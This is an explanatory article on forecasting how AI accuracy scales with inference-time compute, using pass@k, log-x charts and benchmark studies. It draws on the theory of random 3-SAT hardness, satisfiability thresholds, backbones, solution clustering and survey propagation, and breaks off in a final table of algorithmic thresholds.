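# Forecasting inference-time compute scaling from the structure of problem hardness

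## Test-time compute, accuracy curves and constraint problems

Test-time compute, or inference-time compute, is the computation an AI model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A language model writes its output in small units of text called tokens, and each token takes computation to produce. Reasoning at greater length or attempting the same question many times therefore uses more test-time compute, and it often raises a model's score on difficult questions in mathematics, programming and computer security. Forecasters plot accuracy against compute and extend the curve to amounts of compute that nobody has tried yet. How far the extended curve holds depends partly on how hard the questions are and how widely their hardness varies. Computer scientists have a developed theory of hardness for one family of puzzles, constraint satisfaction problems, and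 can set the expected difficulty of these problems before anyone tries to solve them.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude method for this called budget forcing. A reasoning model normally produces a marker when it has finished thinking. The software suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model goes on reasoning. It can also insert the marker early, so that the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. Accuracy at each enforced length gives one point on a curve of accuracy against reasoning length.

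The alternative is to run the model several times on the same question. The attempts differ because each run involves random choices of wording. A rule then picks one answer, such as the most common one or the program that passes the most tests. Researchers usually call longer reasoning sequential or serial scaling, and repeated attempts parallel scaling. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third category, search over unfinished answers, in which software scores partial solutions and extends the better ones. Many practical systems combine these methods.

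Hariri and colleagues define a scaling curve as expected performance at each budget, a definition that doesn't require the curve to rise. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, give a case where it fell. They set five inexpensive models 100 programming problems each. When a model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public example tests, 31 of the 500 results were better than with a single answer and none were worse. When it wrote three programs and then judged them itself, under a budget cap twice as large, accuracy fell 8.6 percentage points below that of a single answer. The loss came from the judging stage, which sometimes returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at the same cost.

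### Success rate per attempt and pass@k

An instance is one concrete problem from a family, such as one programming exercise. Its success rate per attempt, p, is the probability that a single attempt solves it. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this last probability over every instance in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions.

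Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the measure to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, using 164 hand-written exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Three of the exercises shown in the paper had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With ten attempts, the probability of solving the middle one is 0.84, but for the hardest it is only 0.05. The probability for the hardest rises to 0.39 with a hundred attempts and 0.99 with a thousand. A benchmark of just these three would score 36% at one attempt, 63% at ten, 80% at a hundred and over 99% at a thousand.

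In practice nobody knows p, and evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of attempts. Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per exercise (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the n recorded ones, include no correct answer. Suppose that one attempt in 200 was correct. A random draw of 100 contains it half the time, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.5. The obvious shortcut, putting the observed rate of 0.005 into 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 0.39, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The better formula has a restriction that matters to forecasters: it works only for k up to n. Any statement about more attempts than the evaluator made is an extrapolation.

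Pass@k also gives credit for a correct answer even if nobody can pick it out from the wrong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) calls this quantity coverage and measures it with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with automatic tests, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. That gain was usable because the tests identify the working repairs. On MATH, a set of math word problems, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. But when majority voting or a learned scoring model had to choose the final answer, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

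### The log-x chart

OpenAI popularized one way of plotting these curves when it introduced o1 in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train the model to produce a long chain of thought before replying. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two scatter plots of o1's pass@1 on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. One plot had training compute on the horizontal axis and the other had test-time compute. In both, pass@1 rose steadily from left to right.

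Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) proposed the name "log-x chart" for such plots because "linear-log" and "log-linear" are easy to mix up. OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis, but Ord (2025) inferred in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the test-time plot covered a factor of almost exactly 100, over which accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80%. On a straight line, that is 30 points for the first tenfold increase in compute and 30 for the next. On an ordinary axis, the first 30 points would take up about a tenth of the width and the second 30 would take up the rest. A straight line on a log-x chart therefore means that the compute required grows exponentially with accuracy, which is easy to miss at a glance.

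The line must also flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Ord thinks the straight part is the middle of an S-shaped curve, and adds that some combinations of model, method and benchmark level off below 80%.

The o1 announcement also included results from repeated attempts. On the 2024 AIME exams, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking a majority vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 12%.

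### Constraint satisfaction and 3-SAT

In a constraint satisfaction problem the task is to give values to a set of variables so that every constraint holds. Timetabling and sudoku are everyday examples. The standard specimen in the theory is 3-SAT. Its variables are either true or false, and each of its constraints, called clauses, lists three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation, and at least one of the three must be true. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses:

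1. x₁ or x₂ or x₃
2. not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃
3. not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃
4. not x₁ or x₂ or x₃

We first guess that x₁ is true. This satisfies clause 1, but "not x₁" can no longer satisfy any of the other three. Next we guess that x₂ is true. Clause 4 then holds, but clause 2 requires x₃ to be true and clause 3 requires it to be false. Both can't hold, so we go back and make x₂ false. Clauses 2 and 3 now hold, and clause 4 requires x₃ to be true. The assignment true, false, true therefore satisfies the whole formula. Guessing, simplifying and backing up is the core of DPLL, a 1962 algorithm known by its inventors' initials. Modern programs for such problems (SAT solvers) still build on it.

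Blind guessing would have done well here too. Three variables have eight possible assignments, and each clause excludes exactly one, leaving four, so a random assignment succeeds half the time. In general, a random guess succeeds with probability equal to the number of solutions divided by 2^N, where N is the number of variables. With 30 variables and a single solution, that is about one in a billion. Checking a guess only requires reading through the clauses, so when a solution exists, there is no difficulty in picking the right answer from many candidates, which held back the results on MATH.

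The clause density, written α, is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. In the example it is 4/3. Adding clauses while the variables stay the same raises α and can only remove solutions.

### Polynomial and exponential cost

Algorithms differ in how the compute they need grows with instance size N. Growth is polynomial if compute increases like a fixed power of N, such as N or N², and exponential if it increases like 2^N. Suppose today's compute budget is just enough for an instance of size 100. The table shows the size of the largest instance each algorithm could solve with a bigger budget, rounded down.

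| Cost of an instance of size N | Budget × 2 | Budget × 10 | Budget × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 200 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| N² | 141 | 316 | 3,162 |
| 2^N | 101 | 103 | 109 |

Better algorithms can slow the growth in the last row, but it remains exponential. When the compute required grows as 2^(cN), where N is the number of variables and c is the hardness exponent, each doubling of compute adds 1/c variables. A randomised method that Uwe Schöning published in 1999 solves 3-SAT in time proportional to about (4/3)^N, which makes c roughly 0.415. Doubling compute then adds between two and three variables, and a thousandfold increase adds 24. Forethought gives a similar example from game-playing programs, where alpha-beta pruning skips irrelevant moves and halves the exponent, but the compute required still grows exponentially.

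### The hardest instances and the typical ones

3-SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that the general satisfiability problem, with clauses of any length, is NP-complete. 3-SAT is too, because the general problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

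NP-completeness describes the worst case. An algorithm that is fast on almost every formula but slow on a few contrived ones still does not count as polynomial. Solvers routinely handle circuit-design formulas with tens of thousands of variables, even though these are instances of the same NP-complete problem. A forecaster can therefore infer little from the label alone about how much compute a particular set of questions will need. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that mathematical limits on what a language model's underlying architecture can compute in the worst case have only limited relevance to the average case.

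Typical hardness depends on how the instances are generated. Random 3-SAT formulas are generated by fixing the number of variables, N, and the ratio of clauses to variables, α, then drawing the clauses at random. Hazra and colleagues plot the running time of a standard solver, MiniSAT, on such formulas. The running time is low for small and large α and peaks sharply near α = 4.267, the satisfiability threshold, where random formulas go from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. Random formulas with the same number of variables can therefore take very different amounts of time to solve.

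### The forecasting question

Suppose an evaluator has measured a model's accuracy up to some compute budget. Would accuracy keep improving with ten times more compute, or with a thousand times more?

The measured gain from extra inference compute varies across benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave leading models far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens per attempt added an average of 11.7 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, with only twelve problems in the sample and a reported margin of ±11 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising the budget from about 16,000 to ten million tokens changed the score by 0.3 points. SWE-Bench Pro,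 a software engineering benchmark, also gained only 0.3 points, but its budget less than doubled, from 16 million to 30 million tokens.

Success rates rose more steadily in computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and that about 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved between 10 and 50 million tokens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, however, reports that performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. The two findings are compatible if newer models level off later, and AISI's own data show older models gaining less from large budgets. An apparent plateau may also be a slow rise that would show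 only over a wider range of budgets. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes parallel methods this way, because each further problem often needs exponentially more compute once the easy ones are solved, and the curve looks flat under practical budgets.

A rising curve can have different causes. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from using more because longer tasks take more steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that in security and software work, the compute an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with wide scatter. Where that holds, compute use is close to the first row of the table, and ten times the compute reaches tasks about ten times as long. Repeated sampling can produce a similar-looking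 curve but need far more compute for the same gain. Forethought observed that o1's published line was hard to distinguish from the lines Brown and colleagues got by repeatedly sampling a model.

Performance is hardest to extrapolate on questions the model has not yet solved. If the model's true success rate on an instance is 0.001, an evaluator who makes 200 attempts will see no successes 82% of the time, the same result as for an instance the model can never solve. In 10,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the first instance at least once, but it would still never solve the second. AISI lists estimating high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question. With random constraint problems, a researcher can at least choose N and α, use a solver to establish whether a solution exists, and measure how the required compute grows with instance size.

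## Random satisfiability problems and the density where they become hardest

A random 3-SAT formula with N variables and density α has αN clauses. A program draws each clause independently by picking three different variables at random and negating each with probability 1/2, so the same clause can appear twice. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million possible clauses, and a formula at density α = 4.27 contains 427. Some papers forbid repeated clauses or let a variable appear twice in one clause. The choice makes little difference for large formulas, and Achlioptas and Peres (2018), in *The Threshold for Random k-SAT is 2^k log 2*, note that their results hold in all the common versions.

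Suppose the program adds clauses one at a time. Before the first clause, all 2^N assignments are solutions. Each clause rules out the eighth of all assignments that make its three literals false, although earlier clauses will have already ruled out many of these. Eventually a clause removes the last solution, and the number of clauses at that point is the run's breaking point. Breaking points differ from run to run, but the ratio of the breaking point to N varies less as N grows. The satisfiability threshold is the value this ratio approaches.

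### An upper bound from counting solutions

A given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight patterns of negation makes all three literals false. It satisfies αN independent clauses with probability (7/8)^(αN). There are 2^N assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

2^N × (7/8)^(αN) = 2^(N(1 − 0.1926α)),

where 0.1926 is the base-2 logarithm of 8/7. The exponent reaches zero at α = 1/0.1926, or about 5.19. Above that density the expected number of solutions shrinks exponentially as N grows, and the probability that a formula has any solution can't exceed the expected number. At density 6 with 100 variables, for example, fewer than one formula in 49,000 is satisfiable. Achlioptas and Peres credit the argument to Franco and Paull, who made it in the early 1980s.

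The true threshold is lower because the average number of solutions can be huge even when almost every formula has none. With 1,000 variables at density 4.5, the average is about 10^40, yet nearly all formulas are unsatisfiable. The whole average comes from a tiny minority of formulas that each have an enormous number of solutions.

Those formulas have so many solutions because a formula with one solution usually has others. Suppose we fix an assignment and draw random clauses that it satisfies. Flipping one variable breaks a clause only if that variable supplies the clause's single true literal. Three of the seven patterns a satisfied clause can have contain exactly one true literal, so each variable is the sole support of 3α/7 clauses on average, which is 1.93 at density 4.5. This number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so about e^(−1.93), or 14.5%, of the variables are not the sole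 support of any clause. In a formula with 1,000 variables, about 145 can each be flipped without breaking a clause, and many combinations of these flips also work. Achlioptas and Peres describe a further cause, which they call populism. An assignment is more likely to satisfy the formula if it gives each variable the value that makes most of its literals true, so solutions tend to favor the same values and resemble one another.

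Refined counts lowered the upper bound to 4.506 and later to 4.4898 (Vorobyev, 2026, *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*). The figure of 4.267 comes from the cavity method, which physicists developed for disordered materials. It estimates the number of clusters, groups of solutions connected by flips of one variable at a time. Counting each cluster once, however many solutions it contains, removes the distortion in the simple average. The resulting prediction for 3-SAT is 4.2667 (Marino, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2018, *The Backtracking Survey Propagation Algorithm for Solving Random K-SAT Problems*).

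### The peak in solving time

Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor reported in 1991 that the hard instances of several NP-complete problems lie close to a critical value of some parameter. Their examples included graph coloring and finding a circuit that visits every point of a network exactly once. Instances far from the critical value on either side were mostly easy.

In 1992, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque ran a version of DPLL, the guess-and-back-up algorithm, on random 3-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables and counted its recursive calls. The median count was low at small densities, peaked near 4.3 and then fell. About half of the formulas at the peak were satisfiable. Mitchell and colleagues also showed that other researchers had found random satisfiability problems surprisingly easy because of how those researchers generated their formulas. *Degrees of Freedom for Critical Random 2-SAT*,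 a 2025 paper on the two-literal version of the problem, reprints a similar later plot of the median DPLL time over 10,000 formulas.

Researchers call this shape the easy-hard-easy pattern. At low density there are many solutions and few constraints, so most guesses lead to a solution and the solver rarely has to backtrack. At high density there are no solutions, but there are so many clauses that a few guesses produce a contradiction, and the solver can abandon each line of search early. Near the threshold the solver has to make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction, so it has many more partial assignments to try, and few or none of them lead to a solution.

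### Why small formulas have no sharp threshold

The transition is gradual when N is small. With only three variables, each clause rules out exactly one of the eight assignments, so a formula becomes unsatisfiable once all eight possible clauses have appeared. By elementary counting, 91% of formulas are satisfiable at density 4 (12 clauses). The share falls below 50% between 19 and 20 clauses, at a density of about 6.5, which is far above the threshold for large formulas. It falls below 10% at 33 clauses (density 11).

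With ten variables, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is still gradual. At density 6, which means 60 clauses, the expected number of solutions is 0.34, so at most 34% of formulas are satisfiable. By an inequality from Achlioptas and Peres, the probability of having a solution is at least the square of the expected number of solutions divided by the expected value of the squared number of solutions, which gives a minimum of 13%. With a hundred variables, less than one formula in 49,000 is satisfiable at the same density. A ten-variable formula also can't be set exactly at the threshold of 4.267, because that would require 42.67 clauses. A test on formulas this small can show satisfiability and difficulty changing with density, but not a sudden jump.

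Kirkpatrick and Selman measured how the transition sharpens in a 1994 paper in *Science*. They plotted the share of satisfiable formulas against density for several sizes up to 100 variables, and the curves became steeper as N grew. They then borrowed a method from physics called finite-size scaling and replaced density with

y = N^(1/ν) × (α − α_c) / α_c,

choosing the threshold α_c and the exponent ν so that the curves for different sizes fell on top of one another. The best fit for 3-SAT had α_c = 4.17 and ν = 1.5. With that exponent the width of the transition shrinks as N^(−2/3), so a formula with eight times as many variables has a transition a quarter as wide.

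The exponent cannot be right for large N, even though the fit looked good. David Wilson proved in 2002 that ν must be at least 2 if it exists. Some clauses contain a variable that appears nowhere else in the formula, and such a clause never constrains anything because that variable can always be set to satisfy it. The number of these clauses varies by chance, by an amount of order √N, between formulas of the same size and density. The number of clauses that do matter must therefore vary too, so the transition can't become narrower than roughly N^(−1/2). The scaling law came from formulas with up to 100 variables and fails at larger sizes, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating an accuracy curve because it fits the data well.

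The midpoint of the transition also shifts with formula size. In K-Dense's *Random 3-SAT Phase Transition Benchmark*, a demonstration by an AI company, half of the formulas were satisfiable at density 4.37 with 50 variables and at 4.27 with 100. The test averaged only 35 formulas for each combination of size and density, so both figures are rough. Even so, 4.267 can be the wrong place to mark the expected peak on a chart of small formulas.

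### Proofs that the threshold exists

Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the transition becomes sharp as N grows. As Vorobyev puts it, the densities at which the probability of satisfiability falls below 90% and below 10% become arbitrarily close. Friedgut's proof left open whether the transition settles at one density or keeps shifting as N grows. Mathematicians had already proved that the threshold for 2-SAT, whose clauses have two literals, is exactly one clause per variable. In 2015 Ding, Sly and Sun proved that a fixed threshold exists for all sufficiently long clauses and that the cavity method predicts it correctly, but their proof didn't cover clauses of length three.

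That case is no longer open. Carenini's *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* (2026) showed that the transition spans at most on the order of N/log N clauses, improving on a bound of N/log log N that was more than 25 years old. A second paper by Carenini then tightened the estimate enough to prove that a fixed threshold exists for every clause length of three or more. An OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterwards, which Gamarnik rewrote for human readers in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026).

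OpenAI's argument has two main parts. One shows that for 3-SAT the breaking point typically differs from its average by at most on the order of N^(5/6) clauses, which becomes negligible relative to N as N grows. The other compares formulas of different sizes. Suppose we split the variables into two groups and redraw each clause so that all of its variables come from the same group. This can't make the formula more likely to be satisfiable. A large formula is therefore at least as likely to be satisfiable as two smaller ones are to both be satisfiable, so the density at which it breaks can't be much lower than theirs. Since this density also has an upper bound, it must converge as N grows.

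The exact position of the 3-SAT threshold is less certain than its existence. In October 2026, Vorobyev gave a computer-checked proof that it is at most 4.268. A month later Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, proved that it is no higher than the cavity prediction, which they calculated as about 4.26678429. The best lower bound, 3.52, is much weaker. Hajiaghayi and Sorkin (2003), in *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52*, proved it by analyzing a simple algorithm that finds solutions up to that density, and another team independently found the same bound. Panchenko (2026), in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula*, lists proving that the prediction is exact for every clause length as an open problem. Experiments agree closely with 4.267,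 and few people in the field would expect a different answer.

Panchenko also shows that large formulas just above the threshold are more than a few clauses away from having a solution. At any fixed density above it, there is some fraction ε greater than zero such that, in large formulas, every assignment almost surely violates at least εN clauses.

### Hardness on either side of the threshold

The easy-hard-easy pattern comes from plots that hold N fixed and vary the density, so it doesn't show that only formulas near the threshold are hard. To find out whether solving time grows polynomially or exponentially, we have to hold the density fixed and let N grow. The results on both sides of the peak then differ from what the pattern suggests.

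Above the threshold there is no solution, and a solver must prove that none exists before it can finish. Standard solvers do this by resolution, which combines the clauses "A or x" and "B or not x" into "A or B", where A and B stand for the remaining literals. For instance, "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" give "x₁ or x₂". A refutation is a series of these steps that ends in a clause with no literals, which nothing can satisfy. When DPLL or one of its modern descendants reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its record of dead ends amounts to a resolution proof. The length of the shortest such proof is therefore a lower limit on the solver's work, however well it chooses its guesses.

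Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution proofs of unsatisfiability are exponentially long for random formulas. For 3-SAT at a fixed density of 6, for example, there is a constant ε > 0 such that a large random formula is almost surely unsatisfiable and every resolution proof of this contains at least (1 + ε)^N clauses. The proofs are this long because small parts of a random formula are nearly always satisfiable. A contradiction therefore has to draw on a number of clauses proportional to N, and combining them takes exponentially many intermediate steps. The same reasoning applies at any other fixed density above the threshold.

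The exponent of the running time falls as density rises, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a solver tries every combination of values for s of the variables, where s is small compared with N. About 3αs clauses contain exactly one of these variables, and in half of them the chosen value makes its literal false, which leaves a clause of two literals. The solver then has about 1.5αs two-literal clauses on nearly N variables. Random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at density 1, and checking a 2-SAT formula takes only polynomial time. A contradiction should therefore appear once 1.5αs exceeds N, so s only needs to be of the order of N/α. Beame, Karp, Pitassi and Saks proved in 2002 that the running time of a simple version of DPLL on random 3-SAT is 2 raised to a power proportional to N/α.

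Doubling the density from 10 to 20 therefore halves the exponent, so the same compute refutes a formula with about twice as many variables. The running time is still exponential in N. Formulas with 50 variables look easy at densities above the peak because the exponent is small, but at the same density a large enough formula would exceed any fixed amount of compute. This algorithm runs in polynomial time only if the density grows almost in proportion to N.

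Below the threshold of 4.267, the density at which running time becomes exponential depends on the solver. Coarfa and colleagues tested this in 2000 with three programs that use different methods. At each density they increased N and checked whether the median running time grew polynomially or exponentially. The change came near density 3.8 for GRASP, a descendant of DPLL, and near 3 for CPLEX, which treats the formula as an integer programming problem. For CUDD, which builds a compact diagram of all the solutions at once, it came between 0.1 and 0.5, where a typical formula is trivial for the other two. Other algorithms stay fast at much higher densities, each up to its own limit.

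The exponential lower bound applies to solvers based on resolution, which include nearly all those in use, but not to every possible algorithm. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that counts the solutions of 3-SAT formulas in subexponential time, meaning that its running time eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cN) for every positive c. This overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption that 3-SAT has no such algorithm. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough for the improvement to appear. Anthropic also has a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) compares it with the best guarantee for an ordinary deterministic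 method, 2^(0.4092N). The exponents from ordinary methods are still the relevant ones for any formula a solver could receive in practice.

### The backbone

The backbone of a satisfiable formula is the set of variables that take the same value in every solution. The three-variable example in the previous section had four solutions and no backbone, since each variable was true in some solutions and false in others. Adding the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" removes one solution. x₃ is true in all three remaining solutions, so it is now the backbone.

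Backbone variables make search slow because a wrong guess about one of them removes every solution. The solver cannot detect this immediately. It now has an unsatisfiable formula with one variable fewer and nearly the same density, and must refute this formula before it can back up and try the other value. Near the threshold, a satisfiable formula with a large backbone can therefore take a DPLL solver almost as long as an unsatisfiable one. A solver that happens to guess well may still finish quickly.

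The size of the backbone also determines how likely a new clause is to make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This happens only if all three of the clause's literals involve backbone variables and contradict their fixed values. If f of the N variables are in the backbone, each literal does this with probability f/(2N), so the clause makes the formula unsatisfiable with probability (f/(2N))³. That probability is 1/64 when half the variables are in the backbone. Adding clauses never shrinks the backbone, so from that point the formula becomes unsatisfiable within 64 more clauses on average, whatever its size.

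With a million variables, 64 clauses change the density by only 0.00006, and a backbone that large can exist only just before the threshold. With 100 variables, they change it by 0.64, so formulas with large backbones occur over a wide range of densities. Gamarnik proves a related bound, which is a step in OpenAI's argument. If unsatisfiable formulas count as having no backbone, the expected backbone size, averaged over 3-SAT densities from 0 to 16, is at most on the order of N^(1/3) variables. Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues proposed in 1999 that the backbone's sudden appearance at the threshold helps explain why 3-SAT is hard. In 2-SAT, which is easy, the backbone grows gradually from zero.

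The backbone can be empty while solutions are still hard to reach, because a variable may be fixed within each cluster but take different values in different clusters. Physicists call such variables frozen. Marino and colleagues describe a conjecture that finding a solution takes exponential time once every solution lies in a cluster with frozen variables. An earlier study listed all the solutions of formulas with up to 100 variables and estimated that every solution lies in such a cluster from density 4.254. Marino and colleagues found solutions without frozen variables beyond that density in formulas with a million variables, and concluded that the estimate from small formulas was probably too low.

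## Where efficient algorithms stop working, and why those limits have moved

Large random 3-SAT formulas have solutions up to a density of about 4.267, but many algorithms stop finding them at much lower densities. The algorithmic threshold is the density above which a given algorithm no longer finds solutions in polynomial time.

We can calculate the threshold for the simplest methods. A program called Unit Clause picks a variable at random, gives it a random value and simplifies the formula. Whenever a clause is down to one literal, the program makes that literal true first. It never undoes a choice. Suppose it has set a share x of the variables. A clause has exactly two literals left if the program has set one of its three variables and made that literal false, so there are about 1.5αx(1 − x)²N two-literal clauses on (1 − x)N variables. Their density, 1.5αx(1 − x), peaks at 3α/8 halfway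 through the run. Above density 1, one-literal clauses multiply faster than the program can satisfy them, and eventually two of them contradict each other. So 3α/8 must stay below 1, which puts the program's threshold at α = 8/3, or about 2.67.

Generalized Unit Clause always works on one of the shortest remaining clauses instead of a random variable. Frieze and Suen proved in 1996 that this raises the threshold to about 3.003. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (Bresler and Huang, 2021) lists limits that other researchers have proved for whole families of simple methods. "Myopic" algorithms, which don't track how often each variable appears in the remaining clauses, cannot get past about 3.26. Hajiaghayi and Sorkin's algorithm does track this and reaches 3.52, so 3.26 is not a limit on 3-SAT itself.

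### Clustering, condensation, rigidity and freezing

Physicists hoped to find a more fundamental limit in how the solutions are arranged. At low density, nearly all the solutions of a typical formula form one cluster, so a program can get from almost any solution to any other by a series of small changes. At the clustering density, this set breaks up into exponentially many clusters, and solutions in different clusters differ in a number of variables proportional to N.

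As density rises further, the clusters shrink and many disappear. Beyond the condensation density, a bounded number of clusters contains most of the solutions, according to *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability* (2008). Beyond the rigidity density, a typical solution lies in a cluster with frozen variables. A minority of solutions may still lie in clusters without any, but this minority disappears at the freezing density. Nobody knows the freezing density accurately for 3-SAT or 4-SAT.

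| Density at which | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| solutions split into clusters | 3.86 | 9.38 |
| a few clusters hold most solutions | 3.86 | 9.547 |
| typical solutions have frozen variables | 4.2635 | 9.883 |
| solutions disappear | 4.267 | 9.931 |

These values come from the cavity method. Mathematicians proved in the mid-2000s that clustering does occur when clauses have eight or more literals.

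The clustering density looked like a natural limit for local search, which changes one variable at a time and would have to violate many clauses to move between clusters. Belief propagation, another method, estimates the share of solutions in which each variable is true. *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, the 2007 paper that introduced the condensation picture, reported evidence that local search works up to clustering and belief propagation works up to condensation.

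Neither the clustering density nor the condensation density is a general limit for efficient algorithms. Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling*, tested simulated annealing, a standard form of local search. At each step, the algorithm picks a random variable and flips it if doing so doesn't increase the number of violated clauses. If the flip would increase that number, the algorithm makes it with a probability that falls gradually to zero during the run. This method solved 3-SAT formulas up to density 4.11, while clustering and condensation both occur at 3.86. It also passed both densities on 4-SAT. Clustering and condensation describe typical solutions, meaning those drawn uniformly from the full set. A search algorithm needs only one solution, and the one it finds can be far from typical.

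### Why frozen variables are hard to set

Frozen variables are a more convincing obstacle because, as with the backbone, a solver has to get all of them right to reach any solution in the cluster. Marino and colleagues cite a proof that the share of frozen variables in a cluster is either zero or at least (αe²)^(−1/(k−2)), where k is the number of literals per clause. For 3-SAT at density 4.2, that minimum is 3.2%, or about 32,000 variables in a formula with a million. If a program set each of those 32,000 correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it would get them all right about once in 10^140 attempts.

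The solutions that fast algorithms find are consistent with this explanation. Marino and colleagues checked their solutions to million-variable formulas for frozen variables. They marked a variable as free if every clause containing it had another true literal or a variable they had already marked, and they repeated this until nothing changed. Every variable ended up marked as free, even at densities where typical solutions should have many frozen variables.

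This supports the conjecture that polynomial-time algorithms can find only unfrozen solutions, but it doesn't prove it. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, raises two objections. When clauses are long, all known algorithms fail at densities far below condensation, so frozen variables just below the satisfiability threshold can't fully explain the failures. The theory also doesn't apply to optimization problems with continuous variables, since a variable that can always move slightly is never frozen.

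### Survey propagation

Survey propagation, which Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina describe in detail in *Survey propagation*, came directly out of the physics of clusters. Belief propagation averages over solutions, and this average is misleading when a variable is always true in some clusters and always false in others. Survey propagation instead estimates the share of clusters in which the variable is always true and the share in which it is always false.

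The algorithm estimates the share of clusters in which a particular clause forces a particular variable. A clause forces one of its three variables when the rest of the formula fixes the other two literals as false. If one literal is fixed as false in 30% of clusters and the other in 40%, the algorithm multiplies the shares and estimates that the clause forces its third variable in 12%. Multiplying assumes that the two events are independent, which is exactly right when the formula has no loops of clauses and variables. Random formulas have few short loops. Each estimate depends on others, so the algorithm recalculates them all repeatedly until they settle.

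The estimates then give the fraction of clusters in which each variable is frozen true, frozen false or free. If a variable is frozen true in 90% of clusters and frozen false in 1%, setting it to true rules out only about 1% of the clusters. Survey-inspired decimation sets the variables most strongly biased toward true or false, simplifies the formula and recalculates the estimates. When the estimates no longer show any frozen variables, it passes the remaining easy formula to a local search program.

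This algorithm solves 3-SAT in nearly linear time up to a density of about 4.2525. It fails beyond that partly because it never corrects an early choice, even if later ones make it look bad. In *A backtracking survey propagation algorithm for K-satisfiability*, Parisi proposed releasing variables whose values now look bad and setting them again. On a formula with 100,000 variables at density 4.25, the original algorithm ran out of clusters before it reached a solution. With backtracking in 25% or 40% of the moves, it reduced the formula to one that was easy to solve.

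Marino and colleagues later used nine backtracking moves for every ten forward moves. Each variable then gets a value about ten times on average, so a run takes about ten times as long, but the running time still grows only slightly faster than N. Extra compute helped far more when it was used to revise choices within a run than when it was used to run the same program again. When the program failed on a 4-SAT formula, a second run succeeded less than 1% of the time.

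### Thresholds for 3-SAT and 4-SAT

| Algorithm | Growth of running time | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Unit Clause | N | 3.003 | 5.54 |
| Simulated annealing | N³ | 4.11 | 9.60 to 9.67 |
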